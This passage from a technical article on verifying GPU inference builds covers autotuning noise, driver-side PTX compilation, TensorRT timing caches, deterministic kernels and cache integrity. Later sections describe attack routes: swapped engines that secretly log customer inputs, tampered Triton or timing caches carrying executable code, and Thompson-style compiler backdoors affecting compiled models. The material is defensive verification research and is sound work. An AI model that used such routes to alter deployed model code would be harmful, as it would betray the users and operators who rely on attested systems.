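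The 9:00 measurement covers the compilers and their source code, but not the cubins from 9:02 and 11:30, which didn't exist yet. If the server restarts the next morning and the autotuner picks a different configuration from several with similar timings, the launch measurement will be the same. A matching launch measurement is therefore evidence about how the server makes its kernels, but the clinic needs a further argument or a later record to connect that evidence to the kernels themselves.

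An operator can narrow the gap by putting a filled cache into the image, so that the measurement includes the finished kernels. Red Hat's *Skip the jitters fast trusted model kernels with oci caching* (2026) describes a tool that packages Triton and vLLM caches as container images for reuse. If no package fits the GPU, the server compiles the kernels at run time. Red Hat considers this fallback an advantage over compiling everything in advance, which would fail in that case.

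For a verifier, it would be better if the server failed when a cache entry was missing, because it would then never run a kernel that the measurement left out. A version of vLLM for Amazon's AI chips has a setting that treats a missing entry as a fatal error. AWS documents it for operators who have compiled everything beforehand, and it is off by default.

### The driver as the last compiler

A program compiled long before deployment can still be compiled further on the serving machine, because the GPU driver compiles any PTX for which the program has no suitable cubin. This compiler is part of the driver, so installing a new driver also installs a new compiler.

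Running nvcc with `-arch=sm_80` produces a file containing a cubin and PTX, both for compute capability 8.0. On GPUs of version 8.0 or 8.6, the driver loads the cubin. On a GPU of version 9.0, the cubin won't load, so the driver compiles the PTX instead. The file and its hash are the same in all three cases, but on the 9.0 GPU the machine code depends on the installed driver.

A program can depend on run-time compilation without anybody planning it. According to NVIDIA, nvcc targets compute capability 7.5 if the developer names no architecture, so a program built with the defaults depends on the driver's compiler on every GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher.

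The driver discards its stored translations after an upgrade, so installing a driver security update may change the machine code of every program that relies on PTX, even though the program files haven't changed. A verifier that measures the driver along with the rest of the system would know which compiler translated the PTX, but still wouldn't have a hash of the resulting machine code.

Shipping cubins avoids the translation if one of them runs on the GPU. Up to compute capability 9.x, a cubin runs on any GPU with the same major version as its target and an equal or higher minor version. The developer can also leave out the PTX, for instance by having nvcc generate only `sm_90` code. The program then fails on a GPU that none of its cubins support, instead of running code that nobody has hashed.

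From compute capability 10.0 onward, the driver may rewrite a cubin to suit a different chip in the same family, which NVIDIA calls off-target finalization. For example, it would rewrite a cubin built for version 10.0 to run on a GPU of version 10.3. By default, the driver rewrites each kernel only when the program first launches it, and it doesn't cache the result. A hash of the cubin on disk would therefore not be a hash of the code on the GPU. To avoid this, the developer has to ship a cubin for the exact architecture, which needs no further finalization.

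Programs that must start from PTX can instead translate it to machine code outside the driver, using the library described in NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs*. The library's version follows the CUDA toolkit, and developers can link it into their program, so a driver update doesn't replace it. The application also receives the machine code before loading it and could hash it then. With the driver's own compiler, translation and loading are a single step, and the application has no control over the cache.

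TensorRT engines may also depend on this step. In a post on fatbins, NVIDIA wrote that it wants TensorRT to store cubins for existing architectures and PTX for future ones. An engine built that way could run on a GPU that didn't exist at build time, but the driver would generate part of its machine code at run time.

### Libraries that choose kernels by rule

Programs can also choose kernels without timing them. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix arithmetic and its cuDNN library for neural-network operations each contain many kernels for the same task. Both provide heuristics, which are rules that predict a fast kernel from facts such as the size and layout of the matrices. A program can get a list of suitable configurations from cuDNN's heuristics without running any of them. Timing noise can't affect these predictions, so the choice should be the same every time for the same library version,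 hardware and request.

NVIDIA sells GPUs of the same architecture with different numbers of processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100, for example, has 132 SMs in one version and 114 in another. In the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quoted NVIDIA's promise that cuBLAS routines from one toolkit version give the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of SMs. That promise doesn't cover comparisons between the two H100 versions. The quotation dates from the time of CUDA 9.1, so a verifier should check the wording for the version in use.

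According to NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, no cuDNN routine is guaranteed to give the same bits across GPU architectures, but most routines from one version do so across runs on GPUs of the same architecture. The exceptions, which include several gradient routines used only in training, let threads add to one memory location in no fixed order, so their results can differ even between runs on one GPU.

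Updates to the library can also change the kernel. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* reports that version 13.6.0 introduced a fault that made the heuristics for one type of matrix multiplication pick slow algorithms for matrices with a certain layout. Version 13.6.1 fixed it. Installing the patch would presumably change which kernels a server runs, even if the model and serving software stayed the same.

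According to the same notes, one matrix routine could produce incorrect results on B300 and Rubin GPUs with a 4-bit number format, but only when it used a particular algorithm with a particular setting. Two servers with the same library and model could have selected different algorithms, and one could have returned incorrect results while the other did not. A reviewer might therefore care which kernel ran.

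For one set of matrix functions, NVIDIA warns that even the same call with the same inputs may give different bits if the number of threads changes or if the matrix has different spacing between its rows or columns in memory. Results can vary for more reasons when a program can switch between whole libraries. PyTorch offers several interchangeable implementations of attention and doesn't guarantee that their results match bit for bit.

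### Byte differences that timing doesn't cause

Some builds differ even when the compiler makes the same decisions. In the nvcc case described earlier, the constant whose symbol name kept changing was inside an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that keeps names private to one file. The compiler generates a unique name for the namespace to prevent clashes with other files. After the user removed the namespace, every build produced identical output.

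The CUDA 12.6 user who reported this filed a bug with NVIDIA, and nobody in the thread has reported a fix. But according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive*, CUDA 12.9 introduced `--frandom-seed`, the option for keeping generated names the same. Its description closely matches the problem, although neither source includes a test of the option on the user's file. Developers have to set the option themselves, so a build script that omits it will probably still produce changing names.

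Developers also have to give each source file a different seed, presumably so that two files can't get the same private name. The seed can be any text, and a file's path within the project would be convenient because it is unique and the same on every machine.

nvcc has several other sources of variation, and NVIDIA documents an option for each:

| What varies | How to fix it |
|---|---|
| Random numbers in symbol names | Set `--frandom-seed` for each file |
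| Names of temporary files stored in the object file | Use `--objdir-as-tempdir` |
| The C++ compiler, which nvcc takes from the search path | Name the compiler with `--compiler-bindir` |
| The GPU target under `-arch=native`, which depends on the GPUs in the build machine | Name the architecture |
| The default compression of GPU code, which may change between nvcc versions | Set `--compress-mode` and fix the toolkit version |

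The first two rows concern labels, which a developer can make constant without changing what the program does. The compression setting doesn't change the GPU's instructions either, but the choice of compiler and target can. Developers can keep that choice constant too, but they need to record it as an input to the build.

Developers have to remove these differences before the build, or at least before the machine measures the file. An auditor might compare two object files by deleting the changing numbers from both and hashing the remainder. Matching hashes would be good evidence that the files differ only in their labels. But the hash in an attestation covers the original bytes, so the hash of the auditor's cleaned copy wouldn't match it unless the attested machine cleaned its file the same way.

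### Identical generated code, different gradients

Comparing the generated code can miss a choice made later, as a case from PyTorch shows. FlexAttention is a PyTorch attention function that lets users supply their own rule for adjusting the scores between tokens. In an October 17, 2025 post, drisspg (2025) examined how to make its output bitwise identical on every run. Earlier guidance had recommended fixing input shapes at compile time and using Inductor's default mode, which avoids the most extensive tuning.

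A test script at first gave the same results each time. But this proved little, since the same configurations might have won every contest by a comfortable margin. drisspg therefore switched on a test setting that makes the tuner pick configurations at random. The gradients for two of the three inputs to attention, the queries and the keys, now differed between runs, while the gradient for the third, the values, stayed identical. (Gradients are the numbers that tell a training program how to adjust the model.)

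drisspg ruled out the two obvious causes. The tuner consistently used one configuration for FlexAttention's gradient calculation, and Inductor generated the same code in each run.

The formulas for attention explain why only two gradients changed. Let Q, K and V be the matrices of queries, keys and values, P the matrix of attention weights, and O = PV the output. Let dO be the gradient with respect to the output. In standard attention, leaving out a constant scaling factor, the gradients are:

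- dV = Pᵀ dO
- δᵢ = Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ dOᵢⱼ (one sum for each row i)
- dS = P ∘ (dO Vᵀ − δ), where ∘ multiplies matching elements
- dQ = dS K and dK = dSᵀ Q

The sum δ is used to compute dS, which in turn is used to compute dQ and dK, but dV does not depend on δ. An error or rounding difference in δ would therefore produce the pattern that drisspg saw.

PyTorch computes δ in a small kernel that runs before the main one. Inductor generates this kernel itself and tunes it separately, so the check on FlexAttention's own configuration didn't cover it. The generated code was probably identical because it left the choice among several ways of dividing up the sum until run time. When drisspg forced Inductor to always divide the sum the same way and applied a related bug fix, repeated runs gave identical results. For ordinary users, the post recommends the PyTorch setting `torch._inductor.config.deterministic`,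 which also removed the differences.

The test picked configurations at random, so it shows that tuning can change the gradients, but not how often ordinary timing noise would change them. The problem affects only training, because inference runs just the forward pass, which doesn't use δ. For the forward pass, drisspg still considers the earlier guidance correct, including the requirement to fix the input shapes. With flexible shapes, the compiler uses more conservative assumptions to divide up the data, so results for the same input can round differently depending on whether its length was known at compile time.

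## Making builds repeatable with recorded choices and fixed kernels

PyTorch's deterministic setting stops the compiler from choosing certain kernels by timing. Developers who want to keep the speed of tuned kernels can instead make the timings less noisy, or record the choices from one build and reuse them in the next.

### Reducing the noise

NVIDIA suggests locking the GPU's clock before a build, which removes one of the sources of timing noise described earlier. It also suggests averaging over more runs than the default minimum of four, though this makes the build longer. NVIDIA says only that these steps can improve determinism.

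Averaging more timing runs makes builds more repeatable, but only slowly. In the earlier example with 50 near-tied layers, two builds would still almost never match at eight runs per tactic. Even if a build usually repeats on the operator's machine, an auditor cannot tell from that which tactic was chosen there when the timings were close.

### The timing cache

TensorRT can save how long each tactic took for a particular layer configuration in a timing cache. If a developer loads the cache before the next build, the builder reuses those timings instead of measuring again. In the earlier ResNet example, the second build would have reused the first build's timings of 43.2 and 48.0 µs and chosen the "interior" kernel again instead of switching to "medium".

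The builder looks up a cache entry by the layer's parameters and the configuration of its input and output tensors. The cache is specific to the GPU, the CUDA and TensorRT versions, and any builder settings that can change how a layer is implemented, such as the TF32 flag. A developer can override the check for mismatches in these with `ignore_mismatch`, but NVIDIA advises against it because timings from another setup may lead the builder to choose unsuitable tactics.

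If the cache has no entry for a layer, the builder times that layer and adds the result. The new timing is as noisy as any other, so an operator should publish the cache as it stands after the build. The cache covers only the most common layer types, including convolutions, matrix multiplications, pooling and element-wise operations. The builder presumably times other layers, such as those that pick the largest values in a tensor, again in every build.

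NVIDIA's documents differ on how reliably reusing a timing cache makes builds repeatable. Its performance guide says that reusing a cache with the same network and settings can make TensorRT select an identical set of tactics. NVIDIA's *nvinfer1::ITimingCache Class Reference*, for version 10.14.1, lists as a known issue that the same cache may not guarantee reproducible builds in all cases. Docs.rs' *Struct ITimingCache*, which documents a Rust interface to the library, warns more narrowly that tactics and data formats may vary between rebuilds if the network uses weak typing. In this older mode, the builder chooses the precision. Version 11.0 removed weak typing, so this exception should no longer apply, but that doesn't guarantee reproducible builds.

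A timing cache is easy to publish because the file is small, usually a few megabytes or less, according to an NVIDIA post about deploying TensorRT on PCs. NVIDIA also says that a build that finds all its timings in the cache needs only the CPU, so other work on the GPU can't disturb it. But the post is about users who have a GPU, and NVIDIA doesn't say in it that TensorRT can build an engine on a machine without one.

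### Assigning one tactic to each layer

An editable timing cache lets a developer name the tactic for a layer, whereas an ordinary cache determines the tactic indirectly, through the timings. Older versions of TensorRT had an interface for this called `IAlgorithmSelector`, and NVIDIA's *algorithm selector* documents a recorder that saved the selected tactics to a replay file. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* says that the editable cache has replaced the interface. The editable cache accepts exactly one tactic per layer.

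NVIDIA describes the method for developers who want to recreate their own builds. A second party could use it as follows:

1. The operator builds the engine with the flag `kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE` and keeps the cache and the build log. The log lists each layer's name, its key in the cache, the available tactics and the selected one.
2. The operator publishes the model, build settings, software versions, GPU model, cache and log, along with a hash of each file.
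3. The auditor checks the hashes and sets up the same software on the same model of GPU.
4. The auditor loads the cache and uses the function `ITimingCache::update` to assign the logged tactic to each layer.
5. The auditor builds the engine with the same flags and compares the new log with the published one.
6. If the tactics match, the auditor hashes the new engine file and compares it with the operator's.

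Some mistakes in step 4 are easy to notice. According to NVIDIA, `update` returns false if the key doesn't exist or the new value is invalid. If a layer can't use the assigned tactic, the next build reports an error.

Without a record, the engine depends on something that nobody can know in advance:

engine = f(model, settings, toolchain, GPU, timing noise)

With a complete record, the noise no longer matters:

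engine = f(model, settings, toolchain, GPU, recorded choices)

The recorded choices, previously an unpredictable result of the build, are now an input that the operator can publish and anyone can hash. There is good evidence that reusing them makes a model's answers repeatable, since all disagreements between engines disappeared when Shafi and colleagues reused them.

The auditor still depends on the operator's choice of tactics. An operator could deliberately assign a slow or less accurate tactic, but only one that TensorRT offers for the layer. NVIDIA recommends editing the cache when a badly chosen tactic has made an engine less accurate, so an edit isn't suspicious in itself. A timing cache can also contain compiled code, so one from a stranger could be harmful.

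### Saved tuning results in XLA and Triton

XLA can keep its tuning results in a folder or write all the results for one program to a single file and load them later. If the file name ends in `.txt` or `.textproto`, XLA writes text that a reviewer can read. For large tests, OpenXLA recommends that developers export the results once, store them with the source in the code repository, which gives them a version history, and load them on each run.

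XLA tunes any group of operations missing from the file. A group may be missing after a change to the model, or after a compiler update that groups the operations differently. OpenXLA also says that saved results work well in tests only on the type of GPU that produced them.

The auditor may not need to own that GPU. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* explains how to compile for a GPU that isn't present. The user supplies a text description of the GPU, including its compute capability, cache size and memory bandwidth, and either loads saved tuning results or turns autotuning off. This could let an auditor repeat at least the XLA part of a build on an ordinary computer.

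Repeating XLA's choices doesn't help much if the chosen operation gives different results from run to run. Sergachev's *[GPU] Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops* added an option that removes such operations from the candidates but still lets XLA tune among the rest.

Triton doesn't keep its timings between runs by default, but a developer can write the winning configuration into the program. For FlexAttention, drisspg recommends tuning extensively during development and then passing the selected settings to the production version through the `kernel_options` argument. In their own Triton kernels, developers can delete every configuration except the winner from the `triton.autotune` list. A hash of the source code then also identifies the chosen configuration, so no separate record is needed.

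Saved results can also fail silently. AMD's *Offline autotune configs* describes saved tuning files for FlyDSL, a tool for writing GPU kernels. If a file is missing, unreadable or made for a different setup, FlyDSL uses a default configuration or searches again. TensorRT and XLA also measure again when a cache entry is missing. This fallback suits a developer who wants a working program, but an auditor could finish a rebuild without noticing that part of it depended on new timings. The auditor has to check the log for new measurements, or compare the cache before and after the build.

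### The same tactics may not mean the same bytes

NVIDIA's statement about timing caches concerns tactics, so it doesn't guarantee the matching whole-file hashes that an attestation checks for. Two engines with identical tactics could still differ in a generated name, the order of some entries or unused bytes between fields. The old forum reply in *TensorRT ICudaEngine serialization size is different for the same uff file INetworkDefinition* doesn't resolve this, because its expectation of identical files applies only to repeated saves of one engine, not to separate builds with the same tactics.

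No published test appears to compare the hashes of engine files built with the same timing cache. A simple test would be to build an engine, save the completed cache, build two more engines with it and compare their hashes, then repeat the build on a second machine with the same GPU model. If the hashes matched for a wide range of networks, an operator could reasonably publish one as a reference value. If they didn't, an auditor would have to work out which bytes differed, and why, in a proprietary file format.

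A successful rebuild would also leave the auditor dependent on NVIDIA. TensorRT's builder is closed source, so the auditor can confirm that a particular version of the library turns these inputs into this engine, but can't recompile the library to check what it does. The auditor also needs access to that version and a matching GPU for as long as the engine is in use. The method doesn't work for TensorRT-RTX, a related library for NVIDIA's RTX graphics cards, because, according to Docs.rs, timing-cache operations do nothing in that library.

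### Kernels with a fixed order of summation

Developers can avoid having to record timings by choosing a configuration in advance and never tuning again. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* for the linear layers of language models, which are matrix multiplications and account for most of the arithmetic. Their system, ReproFuse, aims to give the same output bits on different GPUs.

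ReproFuse uses Triton kernels that do all arithmetic with IEEE 754 fused multiply-add instructions and never use Tensor Cores, whose internal rounding differs between GPU generations. The kernels take their configuration from the matrix dimensions, without autotuning, and add partial sums in a fixed order. For batches of up to 64 requests, they do the same calculation for each request whatever the batch size.

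GPUs often split a long sum into segments and add the partial sums in whatever order they finish. ReproFuse instead stores the partial sums and has a second kernel add them from the first segment to the last. The number of segments depends only on the length of the sum, whereas a common alternative is to base it on the number of processors in the GPU. For one matrix shape, one such rule chose 2 segments on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100, which led to different rounding.

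The researchers switched off one rule at a time and compared the results on those three GPUs. With all four rules on, the results matched across the GPUs in every test case.

| Rule switched off | Result | Cost of keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No Tensor Cores | 0 of 9 cases matched across the GPUs | Median kernel 2.4 times slower than with TF32 when generating tokens, 5.6 times slower when reading prompts |
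| No autotuning | 7 of 9 matched | 1.4 percent more time at the median, 21.9 percent at worst, on shapes from real models |
| Fixed order of summation | 1 of 6 matched | None (4.2 percent faster at the median) |
| Same calculation at every batch size | With tuning for each size, results were independent of batch size in 4 of 18 combinations of shape and GPU | 2 to 9 percent more time on the A100 and H100 at a batch size of 32 |

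The autotuning test also measured how unstable tuning can be. Given the same list of candidates on each GPU, the tuner selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one A100 changed the winner for 1 of the 9. Yet the 72 candidates for token generation produced only 4 distinct outputs, because with the other rules in force, most settings changed the schedule but not the order of the additions. A verifier who checked only outputs would therefore miss most configuration changes.

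Cooper and colleagues also tested ReproFuse in complete language models, running three models on four sets of questions and always selecting the most probable next token. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31 and 100 percent of the questions in each set produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast, an earlier method that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, reduced this to at most 0.51 percent. With ReproFuse, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set had no differences, and the twelfth had one differing answer, which the researchers traced to an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't replace.

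Their measurements also help to explain why higher precision alone isn't enough. The chosen token changes when a rounding difference is larger than the gap between the two best candidates. Cooper and colleagues measured this gap as a difference in log-probability. A gap of 0.1, for example, makes the best token about 10.5 percent more likely than the next. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x was roughly ρx, where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17. If changing GPUs shifts the gap by an amount Δ, and half of these shifts favour the second-best token, the chance of a change at one token is about

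p = ½ρ|Δ|,

and the chance that an answer of L tokens changes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If ρ is 0.1 and the answer has 1,000 tokens, the median shift in the gap under ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 0.063, gives a 96 percent chance of a different answer. LayerCast's median shift between the A100 and L40S, 0.000018, gives a chance of about 0.09 percent. Greater precision makes a different answer proportionally less likely, but only identical arithmetic rules it out.

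ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast end to end. LayerCast writes a 32-bit copy of the weights to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, while ReproFuse reads the 16-bit weights and expands them inside the processor. But LayerCast is a slow baseline, and the table shows how much speed the kernels lose by avoiding Tensor Cores.

With ReproFuse, Triton still compiles a different cubin for each GPU architecture, and Cooper and colleagues compared hashes of outputs, not of cubins. But the fixed configurations should make the compiled kernels easier to reproduce on any one type of GPU, since noise no longer affects which configuration the kernel uses.

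### Deterministic compiler settings

PyTorch users can get some of the same benefits without writing new kernels. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* describes a setting that makes PyTorch use deterministic versions of its operations and raise an error for listed operations that have none. The setting also turns on the Inductor compiler's deterministic mode, which drisspg used to make FlexAttention's gradients repeatable.

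In this mode, Inductor doesn't time alternative kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention. It uses the kernels that PyTorch would run without the compiler. For sums and similar operations, it picks a Triton configuration by fixed rules. It also doesn't test whether padding a matrix with extra elements would make multiplication faster.

PyTorch describes these as the timing tests that affect numerical results, so other timing tests may still run. For example, a kernel that adds 1 to every element of a tensor gives the same answer whatever its block size, so Inductor could choose a different block size on another day, and run different machine code, without violating its guarantee. The guarantee also covers only repeated runs on the same software and hardware.

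A general setting may not affect every kernel. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes the deterministic mode in Primus, AMD's software for training models. This mode turns off `torch.compile` and several kinds of autotuning, but doesn't control the Triton kernels written specifically for the DeepSeek-V4 model. AMD found two groups of these kernels that prevented bit-identical training, and developers have to switch them off separately. AMD now has a test that fails whenever someone adds a new kernel of this kind without reviewing it. Cooper and colleagues similarly found that PyTorch's switch for turning off TF32 had no effect on their Triton kernels, so they had to specify the precision in each operation.

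AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation, and advises against it for production training because of the lost speed.

### The price of batch invariance

A batch-invariant kernel gives each request the same result regardless of which other requests the server batches with it. This removes the variation between batches described earlier, which helps a verifier who reruns requests and compares the answers. Two builds of the kernel can still have different hashes, so a verifier needs a reference value for each build.

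Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published batch-invariant kernels for the main operations of a language model in September 2025. With them, the company got bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) reports a throughput overhead of about 61.5 percent, measured in a separate speed test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Developers of SGLang, an open-source server for language models, later combined the kernels with CUDA graphs, which launch a sequence of kernels at once, and reduced the overhead to about 34 percent.

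These percentages may overstate the loss of capacity. "Overhead" usually means extra running time, and a job that takes 61.5 percent longer has 38 percent less throughput. On the same reading, SGLang's figure would mean a loss of about 26 percent.

Cooper and colleagues more recently measured a much smaller performance loss from batch invariance, 2 to 9 percent, but their figure isn't directly comparable. It covers only single matrix multiplications, not attention. Their kernels also already ran without Tensor Cores, so batch invariance added only a small amount to a larger performance loss.

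An operator may not need to accept this overhead on every request. Hatta describes LLM-42, a system that generates text with ordinary fast kernels and then checks it against a deterministic calculation. If the two disagree, the system discards the affected tokens and generates them again. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers, so a server could run the check only for customers who ask for it. According to Cooper and colleagues, LLM-42 makes answers repeatable only on GPUs of the same architecture.

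## Whether measuring the compiler's inputs is enough

Recording tactics and fixing kernels make a TensorRT build easier to repeat, but the resulting engines may still not be byte-identical. A verifier could instead check the model, compiler and settings used to build the engine. These stay the same from one build to the next, so they can have reference values even when the engine can't.

### The build as a function

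Let A be the compiled artifact that a server runs, such as an engine or a set of cubins, and let B be the build process:

A = B(source, weights, toolchain, settings, hardware and driver, caches, noise)

The source includes the model's computation graph and any kernel code. Noise is anything that can still vary when all the other inputs are the same, mainly the timing of candidate kernels. D, for "declared", denotes those other inputs, and H(D) is their combined hash.

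If noise has no effect on the build, D determines A, so two servers with the same H(D) run the same artifact, even if the verifier has never seen it. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the machine code differs, because correcting a typo in a comment changes H(D) but usually not A.

If noise does have an effect, D determines only a set of possible artifacts:

S(D) = {B(D, n) : n is any noise that could occur}

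In the earlier 40-layer example, this set has about 1.1 trillion members, but one input hash covers them all.

A matching input hash is a good reason to trust the running code under three conditions:

- Completeness: D includes everything, apart from noise, that can affect A.
- Honest production: the measured compiler really made the running code from D, and nobody altered it afterwards.
- Acceptability: the verifier would accept every member of S(D).

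### Caches as missing inputs

If D leaves out an input, somebody can change that input, and therefore A, without changing H(D). Developers can look for omissions by changing one thing at a time and rebuilding. If A changes and H(D) doesn't, D is incomplete. But this test works badly for builds that also depend on noise, because A may change anyway, and it only covers the things developers think to change.

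Caches are especially easy to overlook because they are the output of an earlier build. TensorRT's timing cache, for example, holds JIT-compiled code by default as well as timings, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA tells developers to treat the file as an executable build input by loading it only from a trusted store, checking its integrity and origin, and restricting who can write to it.

Someone who supplies a timing cache may therefore be able to introduce their own code, as well as steer the builder towards one of TensorRT's own tactics. A verifier has to include the cache in H(D), but the hash doesn't show whether the code inside the cache came from the published source. NVIDIA provides the flag `kDISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE` for caches that cross a trust boundary. If the operator sets it before creating the cache and the auditor sets it before loading the file, the cache should contribute only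 timings.

Developers can use a timing cache without knowing it. The user guide for Torch-TensorRT, a library that compiles parts of a PyTorch model into TensorRT engines, is PyTorch's *Engine Caching*. It says the timing cache is always active with standard TensorRT and that the library saves it by default in a folder under `/tmp`. The second build on a machine can therefore depend on the first. Many Linux systems clear `/tmp` when they restart, so restarting could also change the result, even with the same model, versions and settings.

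Torch-TensorRT can store whole engines too, if the developer turns this on. This saves time, because building engines for a large model can take minutes to hours. A design document, also called *Engine Caching*, describes the steps. The library splits the model into parts, sets all the weights in a part to zero and hashes the result. If the cache has an engine under that hash, the library loads it and copies in the current weights. Otherwise it builds a new engine and saves it.

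Suppose a hospital compiles a model on Monday, trains it further overnight without changing its structure, and compiles it again on Tuesday. Both versions have the same key. Tuesday's model therefore runs on Monday's engine, with new weights but with the kernels that won Monday's timing runs. A verifier can draw several conclusions from this design:

- The cache key doesn't identify the model, so the verifier needs a separate hash of the weights.
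- The noise that matters is Monday's, and a complete account of Tuesday's build has to include the engine file from Monday.
- The key doesn't cover the bytes of that engine file. If somebody replaced it with another engine, the key would still match.

Even an honest operator may not know whether a build reused an engine. The cache has a default limit of 5 GB, and when it is full the library deletes the least recently used entries. Whether a build can reuse an earlier engine therefore depends on how many other models the machine has compiled since. Developers can also keep the cache in a remote store, and the guide includes sample code for Amazon S3. A server set up this way can download executable code after launch, so the launch measurement won't include it.

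Triton's kernel cache has a similar weakness. Triton loads whatever cubin it finds under a matching key, and Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) points out that Triton performs no additional checks when it loads a file.

In a store that names each file after the hash of its contents, anyone who loads a file can hash it and confirm that it matches its name. Triton's cache instead bases each file's name on the inputs it was supposedly compiled from. To check that name, a verifier would have to compile the kernel again, which is the work the cache was meant to save.

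Red Hat considers it unclear whether an attacker could exploit this directly, but thinks corrupted files and crashes are quite possible. On an ordinary server the danger may be small, because someone who can write to a program's cache folder can often change the program as well. On an attested server, however, the cache is the easier target if the measurement leaves out its folder, because the measurement would reveal a changed program file but not a changed cubin.

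Checking Triton's own folder isn't enough either, because PyTorch and vLLM copy compiled kernels into their own caches and load them from there. A check added to Triton's cache manager would examine a kernel only the first time it is loaded. The verifier needs to know about every cache on the machine, including the driver's store of translated PTX.

Lists of compiler inputs are easy to get wrong, so it is safer for the operator to measure a whole disk image and prevent the server from reading code or settings from anywhere else. The measurement then covers every file that influences the build, including any that nobody thought to list. It doesn't cover the GPU, so the verifier still needs separate evidence of the GPU's model and firmware.

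### Did the measured compiler make this engine?

A complete list of inputs doesn't show that the engine on the server was built from them. An operator might build an engine and publish correct hashes of the model, TensorRT release and build settings. If an administrator then replaced the engine with one that also writes every customer's input to a hidden file, the published hashes would still be correct. Since TensorRT loads engines as native code without a sandbox, the new engine could do almost anything that the serving program can.

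Timing noise makes this kind of replacement hard to detect, because a rebuilt engine may have a different hash even if the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could blame any discrepancy on a near-tie between two kernels.

When several customers share a deployment, NVIDIA recommends building engines on a trusted host and sending them to the inference server over a signed, integrity-checked channel. This protects the operator from outsiders who might tamper with the file in transit. It doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator controls the trusted host and the signing key. That customer needs evidence from hardware that the operator can't override. The serving machine can compile the code inside its own TEE, or a separate attested builder can sign a statement about what it built.

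Both arrangements show that a particular compiler ran, but the compiler may itself be malicious. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why reading its source code doesn't rule this out. Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so the old version of a compiler builds the new one and can pass on information that no longer appears in the source.

Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, character number 11, written `\v`. A programmer defines `\v` as 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself, because the existing compiler already translates `\v` to 11 and will build that translation into the next compiler.

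A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson's altered compiler recognised the source of the Unix login program and added a secret password. It also recognised the compiler's own source and added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then remove the alterations from the source, and later versions of the compiler would still contain the backdoor. He concludes that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" can protect people from untrusted code.

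TensorRT's builder and ptxas are closed source, so a verifier can't read their source code. Measuring the binaries is still worthwhile because it prevents an operator from using a specially altered compiler for one customer, since the hash wouldn't match the version NVIDIA distributes to everyone. The verifier already has to trust NVIDIA for the GPU, its firmware and its driver, so relying on NVIDIA's compilers adds more code to trust but no new supplier. Triton, PyTorch and the C++ compiler do add other suppliers.

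### Which members of the set are acceptable

If D is complete and the measured compiler actually produced the engine, the verifier can infer that A belongs to S(D), but not which member it is, so it must accept any member.

Whether measuring the compiler's inputs is enough depends on the verifier's purpose. The clinic in the earlier example mainly wants to know that no code copies its scans to a third party. If none of the kernels TensorRT can choose does that, it doesn't matter to the clinic which one TensorRT selects as the fastest. An auditor who has tested a model's answers needs more, because a different choice of kernels can change those answers.

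*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines three standards for comparing a compiled classifier with the original. Let M(x) be the list of scores the original model gives to the possible labels for an input x, and C(x) the list from the compiled model. The function argmax returns the label with the highest score.

| Standard | Definition |
|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | C(x) = M(x) for every possible input |
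| Decision equivalence | argmax C(x) = argmax M(x) for every possible input |
| Observable decision equivalence | argmax C(x) = argmax M(x) for every input in a finite test set, usually a random sample |

Suppose the original model scores a scan 0.62 for "benign" and 0.38 for "malignant", and the compiled model scores it 0.61 and 0.39. The two models are not semantically equivalent because their scores differ, but they make the same decision. If the original scores were 0.501 and 0.499, the same change would reverse the decision.

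These definitions compare the original with one compiled model, but a verifier who relies on input hashes needs the standard to hold for every member of S(D). If every engine is decision-equivalent to the original, the engines also make the same decisions as one another. A tolerance gives a looser bound between engines, since two engines that are each within 0.01 of the original's scores can be 0.02 apart.

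Chen and colleagues tested PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime against these standards. They compiled three image classifiers with each compiler, for both an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, which gave 18 combinations. For each combination, they ran 100 random test images through the original and the compiled model.

The scores differed in all 18 combinations, so no compiler achieved semantic equivalence. According to the paper, the largest difference in each combination was below 10⁻⁶, and some were near 10⁻¹¹. Differences near 10⁻¹¹ would be surprising for 32-bit numbers, since neighbouring values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The paper lists the differences as logarithms without giving the base, so the true differences may be larger. None of the decisions changed, so all the compilers achieved observable decision equivalence.

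That is weak evidence for decision equivalence, because 100 images are too few to reveal rare changes. Shafi and colleagues found that 0.1 to 0.8 percent of labels differed between TensorRT engines built from the same model. If compilation changed decisions at those rates, a 100-image test would find no changes about 90 percent of the time at the lower rate and 45 percent of the time at the higher one.

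Other results in the same paper show that such changes do occur. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues compared compiled and original versions of ordinary classifiers and found that they agreed on 99.94 to 100 percent of decisions. At the lowest rate of agreement, compilation changed about one decision in 1,700.

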